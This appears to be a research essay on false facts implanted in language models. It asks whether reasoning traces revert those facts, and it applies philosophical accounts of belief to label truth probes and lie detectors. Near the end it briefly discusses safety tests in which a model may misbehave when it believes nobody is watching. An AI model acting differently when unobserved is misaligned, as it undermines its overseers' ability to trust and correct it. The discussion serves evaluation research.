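### How reasoning models revisit earlier steps

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, which may seem inconsistent with early commitment. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* examined this by labeling the parts of 400 traces. The model typically restates the problem, reaches an interim answer, and then reconsiders it in one or more cycles that begin with words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Some cycles try a new approach, but many only repeat a check the model has already made, which the study calls rumination.

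For example, in one problem a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. The model gets 3 bolts, then repeatedly rechecks what "half that much" refers to and gets 3 each time. A harder problem is to count the ways to seat eight people around a table if three of them sit together. The model first gets 720, which is correct, then tries other approaches that give 240 and 480.

The seating problem shows that reconsidering can change an answer, even a correct one. The study found that accuracy on difficult mathematics rose with trace length up to a point and then fell, and it suggests that models sometimes check a correct answer and wrongly reject it. A new approach to a counting problem can produce a new number, but there are few other ways to work out what temperature professional bakers recommend, so rechecking mostly means consulting the same memory again. So 1,000 tokens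 of reconsideration about cakes would look much more like the robe problem than the seating problem.

Words such as "wait" may also reflect how developers selected DeepSeek-R1's training data, so they aren't reliable signs that the model is reassessing anything.

Trace length might be a better sign of conflict. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 examples of positive and negative reviews, its traces averaged 407 tokens with no labels reversed, 2,412 with 75% reversed and 1,184 with all of them reversed. The traces were longest when most of the examples contradicted the model's prior knowledge but some still supported it. If an implanted fact and an old one compete in the same way, traces should be longest when the two are about equally strong. Slocum and colleagues controlled trace length, so their experiment can't show this.

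### Doubt that training never rewarded

Slocum and colleagues suggest that models keep implanted facts because reasoning training gives them no incentive to criticize their deeply held beliefs. Developers usually train reasoning by rewarding correct answers to math and coding problems. The premises are given in these problems, so a model gains little from doubting them.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions and found that they do not reason as well as they can about what they know unless prompted to think step by step, an instruction they don't need in mathematics. Using memory well is evidently a separate skill, and reinforcement learning on trivia improved it.

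Recalling a fact is different from doubting one. Trivia training also rewards true answers, so if it included a question about cakes, the reward would favor 350°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that challenging firm beliefs may be a niche skill with little use in most tasks, in which case developers may never train for it strongly.

Missing incentives may help explain why SDF facts survive, but they can't explain why Qwen3-32B lost most of the directly edited facts, because the model had the same reasoning training with both methods. The difference has to come from something about the implanted facts themselves. Early commitment can't explain it either, unless an edited model tends to start its reasoning from a different claim than an SDF model does.

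### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would be to insert the old answer into a trace and let the model continue. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used a language model to write a false mathematical statement in the first person, starting with words such as "I remember that", then inserted it among the steps of a trace. This design could be adapted to an implanted fact by inserting a true statement instead, such as "I remember that most cakes bake at 350°F."

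The table gives a simplified prediction for each explanation. "Yes" means the old answer should return much more often than in an ordinary trace.

| Test | Both facts stored | Clashing consequences | Role | Early commitment | Doubt not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the trace with the old answer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Insert the old answer after the model has claimed 450°F | Yes | No | No | No | No |
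| Insert a clashing consequence at that point instead | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep the wording but have the model reason in a different role | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| First train the model to check its premises on unrelated subjects | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Each pair of explanations differs on at least one test, but two pairs differ on only one. If the model stores both facts, the old answer should work as a cue anywhere in the trace, but if it commits early, the old answer should work only at the start. The cake transcript is a small piece of evidence for early commitment, because Qwen3-32B brought up 350°F partway through and still chose 450°F. Clashing consequences and unrewarded doubt differ only on the third test. A model that reverts because of a clash should respond when someone points the clash out, while a model that has never learned to question its beliefs should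 ignore it or explain it away.

Researchers would need two controls, since models tend to follow whatever appears in their reasoning. Inserting a temperature that is neither the old answer nor the implanted one, such as 400°F, would show how often the model adopts any number it seems to remember. Inserting 450°F into the unmodified model's reasoning would show how easily the same method overturns a genuine belief.

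It would also help to measure the model's preference throughout the trace instead of only at the end. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes a method that adds up the probabilities of the different ways to write each possible answer. For the cake, the probability of the implanted answer at step *t* would be

*P*ₜ(450) = *A*ₜ / (*A*ₜ + *B*ₜ)

where *A*ₜ is the total probability of continuations such as "450°F" and "450 degrees", and *B*ₜ is the same total for 350. If the model commits early, this number should settle within a few steps and barely move when a researcher inserts the old answer later. If the wording of each step cues one fact or the other, the number should drop whenever the trace mentions an ordinary recipe, even in traces that end at 450°F.

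## What a model believes when its answers differ by context

Suppose a model answers 450°F when asked directly and 350°F after a long reasoning trace. It is tempting to conclude that the model believed 350°F all along. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief guides answers under reflection.
2. The implanted fact does not guide the model's answers under reflection.
3. Therefore the model never believed the implanted fact.

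The second premise is mostly true after direct weight edits, but after SDF it is mostly false except for egregious facts. So the argument applies at most to cases where a model reverts, and in those cases it depends on the claim about reflection.

### Reflection as a test of belief

The philosophers Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler defend something close to that claim for people. Schwitzgebel argues against them in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, using cases in which people sincerely judge one thing but act as if they thought another. In one case, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work is closed for a month. He realizes that he needs another route, but the next day he drives toward the bridge. For Zimmerman and Gendler, belief is what governs thoughtful responses that are sensitive to evidence, so Ben believes that the bridge is closed. Gendler calls the state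 behind his automatic driving an alief. By the same reasoning, the cake model believes 350°F and answers 450°F only out of habit.

Schwitzgebel replies that reasoned and automatic responses are not so separate. Habits also respond to evidence. For example, a person who starts parking in a new lot may soon walk toward it without thinking. And the reasons people give are often "window-dressing" for judgments they reached automatically. The two are even harder to separate in a language model, because the same process, with the same weights, produces the direct answer and every token of the trace. A model can also rationalize in its trace, as when one invented a reason for writing a haiku on a topic that researchers had injected into its activations.

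Reasoning improves a model's recall of true facts, so its answers after reasoning are probably more accurate. But they are a poor guide to what the model believed before it reasoned. If reasoning tends to lead to the truth, even a model that fully believed cakes bake at 450°F might move toward 350°F.

The word "never" in the conclusion also needs support. Someone who thinks 17 × 24 is 398 and then works out that it is 408 has changed their mind, and it would be odd to say they never believed 398. A reasoning trace might change a model's belief in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider whether a model's beliefs should stay stable as it takes in new information within one conversation, but leave the question open.

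The prompts that researchers use to make a model reflect can also give it a reason to change its mind. Asking what is false in a text implies that something is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text makes five independent claims. The model is 90% confident in the implanted one and 99% confident in each of the others. The probability that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁴, or about 13.5%. If the model takes the request to mean that there is an error, the probability that the implanted claim is false becomes

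0.1 / 0.135 ≈ 74%

A perfectly rational model that was 90% sure of the implanted fact would therefore name it as the error. It would do the same with a genuine fact it was 90% sure of.

Models sometimes abandon genuine knowledge. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people talked chatbots into some false claims but not others. If abandoning a claim proved that a model had never believed it, those chatbots would never have believed the truths they gave up. Tests of implanted beliefs therefore need matched genuine facts as a control.

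### What different accounts of belief imply

The argument from reversion also assumes that the model must believe one answer or the other, which several accounts of belief deny. A good test case is the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity. It uses the law in physics problems but recognizes it as false when critiquing a text.

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, as Schwitzgebel summarizes it, to believe something is to show patterns of behavior that other people can usefully classify by attributing that belief. Attributing the inverse-cube law to the gravity model lets us predict its answers to physics problems but not its critiques, and attributing the true law does the reverse. Dennett emphasizes that behavior can fit such a pattern only partially, so his view doesn't require us to choose one law as the model's belief. Which attribution is more useful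 depends on what people ask the model. Someone who gives it only physics problems would do better to attribute the false law.

Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, describes states in which it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they fail to believe it. He treats belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways, and a person can have only some of them. He compares this to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Its owner can reasonably call it stable to a son who wants to play games on an airplane, and unstable to a friend who needs to print a dissertation, but a careful answer gives the conditions under which it crashes. Similarly, the careful way to describe the gravity model is to say that it applies the false law in problems and rejects it in critiques, and there is no further fact about what it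 really believes.

Schwitzgebel rejects two simpler answers. The first is that the person shifts between beliefs, but this doesn't describe their overall attitude when they are thinking about something else. The second is that the person believes both things, which is only confusing until someone specifies in which respects they believe each. Both objections apply to the gravity model. Its weights don't change between conversations, and a physics teacher who knows only that it believes both laws can't predict which one it will use.

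A different approach treats a single mind as divided into fragments, an idea associated with a 1982 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. In a case that Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, adapt from that paper, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east-west when he walks to Leicester Square and north-south when he takes the train. To describe people like Andy, Elga and Rayo use an access table, which lists the information available to someone in each elicitation condition, meaning each kind of situation that calls for an answer or an action. A short one for the gravity model would be:

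| Elicitation condition | Information the model has access to |
|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Finding the error in a text that states the law | The inverse-cube law is false |

Elga and Rayo use two witnesses to a crime to show why the conditions matter. One confidently picks bearded men out of lineups but helps a police artist draw a beardless face, and the other does the reverse. "Confused about the beard" describes both equally well. Similarly, a model with the reverse of the gravity model's pattern would solve problems correctly but defend the false law in critiques. Both models are confused about gravity, but only the gravity model would get a satellite's orbit wrong.

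As a rough guide, Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief to someone when their table predicts enough of the behavior that people associate with that belief. This doesn't clearly settle whether the gravity model believes the false law. They don't accept the rule that someone believes whatever appears in any row of their table, by which the gravity model would believe the false law and also believe that it is false. Lewis tentatively proposed a similar rule for knowledge in 1996.

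Access tables also suggest a different reading of reversion. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga argue that rationality often requires ordinary people to think in ways that make their state of mind more unified. A reasoning trace could do the same for a model by combining information it had used in separate settings. The model would then settle on one answer, but this wouldn't show that it had held that answer in every setting before. Access tables don't explain why a model settles on one answer rather than another, since Rayo and Elga intend them to be neutral about the underlying mechanism. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but a crude simplification.

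All these accounts identify belief largely through behavior. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts Schwitzgebel's account with "deep" ones, which identify a belief with whatever causes the behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein take a deep approach to language models because they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in them from behavior alone. They propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree:

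- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Accuracy and uniformity concern the model's beliefs in general, so one false law hardly affects them. Coherence is a problem if the model represents the law as true in a physics problem and false in a critique. The use condition would be the most informative to test. Researchers could alter the activations so that the model represents the inverse-cube law as false, then check whether it still applies the law in a problem. If it did, the model would be using the formula without relying on any representation of whether it is true, which would explain why its answers differ by context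 without two competing beliefs.

The accuracy condition is a poor fit for implanted facts, because researchers have deliberately made the model wrong about them. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness because accuracy is easier to test, but they note that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on curated or synthetic text. The cake model does quite well by that standard, because it has read 40,000 documents that treat 450°F as normal and its answer is a sensible conclusion from them.

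Hase and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty: there may be no correct set of answers for an edited model to give. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should think both are American or both are Canadian. Nobody can list the consequences of an absurd edit, such as the moon being made of cheese. An inverse-cube law of gravity has the same problem, and a universe context settles only a few of its consequences. So when the gravity model gives an odd answer about planets, researchers often can't tell whether it has failed to absorb the law or has drawn a defensible conclusion from it.

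Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on a small set of facts. In this data, for example, people who studied at a particular architecture school are more likely to be architects. To know the right answers, they also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gives the exact probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to each related fact after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. This is good evidence that edits spread poorly to related facts, but the result doesn't extend easily to a model trained on the whole web, because nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities for such a model.

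Hase and colleagues also give three possible reasons why an edit might fail to carry over to related questions. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be imitating its training data instead of trying to be consistent. In the last case, the model may simulate different authors in different contexts. The gravity model could be writing as a student from the fictional world when it solves problems and as an ordinary physics teacher when it critiques a text, so it would have no single set of beliefs. Training on human feedback pushes models toward one fairly consistent view of the world, so instruction-tuned models may have beliefs of their own, but nobody knows to what extent they do.

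### Choosing the label in elicitation experiments

These disagreements affect experiments that implant a fact to establish what a model knows. Researchers want methods, such as lie detectors and truth probes, that can report what a model knows even when it says something else. Scoring these methods requires ground truth about what the model knows, and Hase and colleagues point out that there is none. Implanting a fact seems to provide it. After training a model on 450°F, researchers can label the model as believing 450°F and count a method as wrong if it reports 350°F.

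If the model states the implanted fact in direct answers but abandons it when reasoning, the method that reports 350°F may be right. In an invented case, a model asserts all 100 of its implanted facts when asked directly. After reasoning, it keeps 40 and returns to its prior knowledge on the other 60. Method A reports the implanted fact for 30 of the 40 kept, and the old fact for everything else. Method B reports the implanted fact for all 40 kept and for 55 of the 60 abandoned.

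| Method | Accuracy if the label is the direct answer | Accuracy if the label is the reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | 90% |
| Method B | 95% | 45% |
| Repeat the model's direct answer | 100% | 40% |
| Always report the old fact | 0% | 60% |

A researcher would choose Method B using labels from direct answers, but Method A using labels from reasoned answers. Neither kind of label can be assumed correct. Labels from direct answers give a perfect score to a method that only repeats the model's direct answers, which defeats the purpose of elicitation. With labels from reasoned answers, the model's belief may have changed during reasoning. If so, a probe that reads the activations before any reasoning could be correct to report 450°F.

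The wrong label can also make honest statements look like lies. Suppose researchers implant the false belief that the correct temperature is 450°F, instruct the model to tell users 350°F, and label those answers as lies. Because the instruction mentions the true temperature, the model may recall what it learned in pretraining. If it now believes 350°F is correct, its answer is honest, and a lie detector that doesn't flag it is working properly.

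### Labels for each context

A better label would be a table, like an access table, with a belief rate for each context. For the cake fact, the rows might be direct questions, questions after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, requests for critique, and practical tasks. Researchers would then score each method against the row for the context in which it runs. For example, they would compare a probe on activations from a direct question with the model's direct answers, and compare a method that reads reasoning traces with the model's answers after reasoning.

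Elga and Rayo say the conditions that define the rows should be fine enough to account for differences in behavior and coarse enough to give a systematic description. If every prompt had its own row, the table would only list the model's answers, and any method could be right about some row. Researchers should also fix the rows before they see how their method performs, because otherwise they can pick the label that suits it.

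Before using an implanted fact as a label, a researcher should run these checks:

1. Measure the belief rate in the exact setting where the method will run.
2. Run the controls for the unmodified model and for genuine facts in that setting too.
3. Reword and negate the questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of some published truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.
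4. Check how the model expresses uncertainty. Hase and colleagues note that a model can show 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by always writing the answer and adding that it is 80% sure. A method that reads only token probabilities would treat these as different beliefs.
5. Apply the method to a model that has instructions to pretend. If the method reports the pretended fact as a belief, it is probably detecting what the model asserts.
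6. Take the label from evidence that the method doesn't use. A researcher who tests a truth probe against labels from another truth probe mostly learns whether the two probes agree.

If the rows for a fact differ, the researcher can leave that fact out or report it separately. Leaving it out gives a cleaner score but selects for plausible facts, since a model's answers about these are the most consistent across settings. The method's accuracy on the remaining facts may then be a poor guide to its accuracy on facts where the answers differ, which is where people most need a way to find out what the model knows.

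### When consistent action is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter much that a model's answers differ by context. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes a fact" to mean that a model behaves as if it does. This is a reasonable standard for testing how a model acts on a premise. To test whether an oven controller written by a model stays safe when the model assumes 450°F, a researcher needs only a model that consistently assumes 450°F while writing controllers, even if it wouldn't defend that temperature in a debate.

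Their attempt to use prompt-conditioned SDF for safety testing gives this some support. They put facts about the model's situation in the tag and tested the model in scenarios designed to bring out harmful behavior. In these early experiments, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. They report that small models often already act as if they believed such prompts, so deepening the belief had little further effect.

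The reply is weaker when researchers want to predict what a model would do outside the test. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that a model believes facts about its own situation, because it may act on such a fact while only going along with what it was told. A model that goes along with the premise that nobody is watching might misbehave because the scenario reads like a story about misbehavior. Even if its actions were consistent, they could be a poor guide to what it would do if it believed nobody was watching.

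The relevant setting also has to include any reasoning the model would do there. For a test that depends on one quick decision, it may be enough that the fact holds in direct answers. Replacing hazardous knowledge with false information is harder, because a user whose experiment fails will ask the model to check its work. A model that behaved like the gravity model would give the wrong formula at first, then recognize it as false when asked to look for the error.
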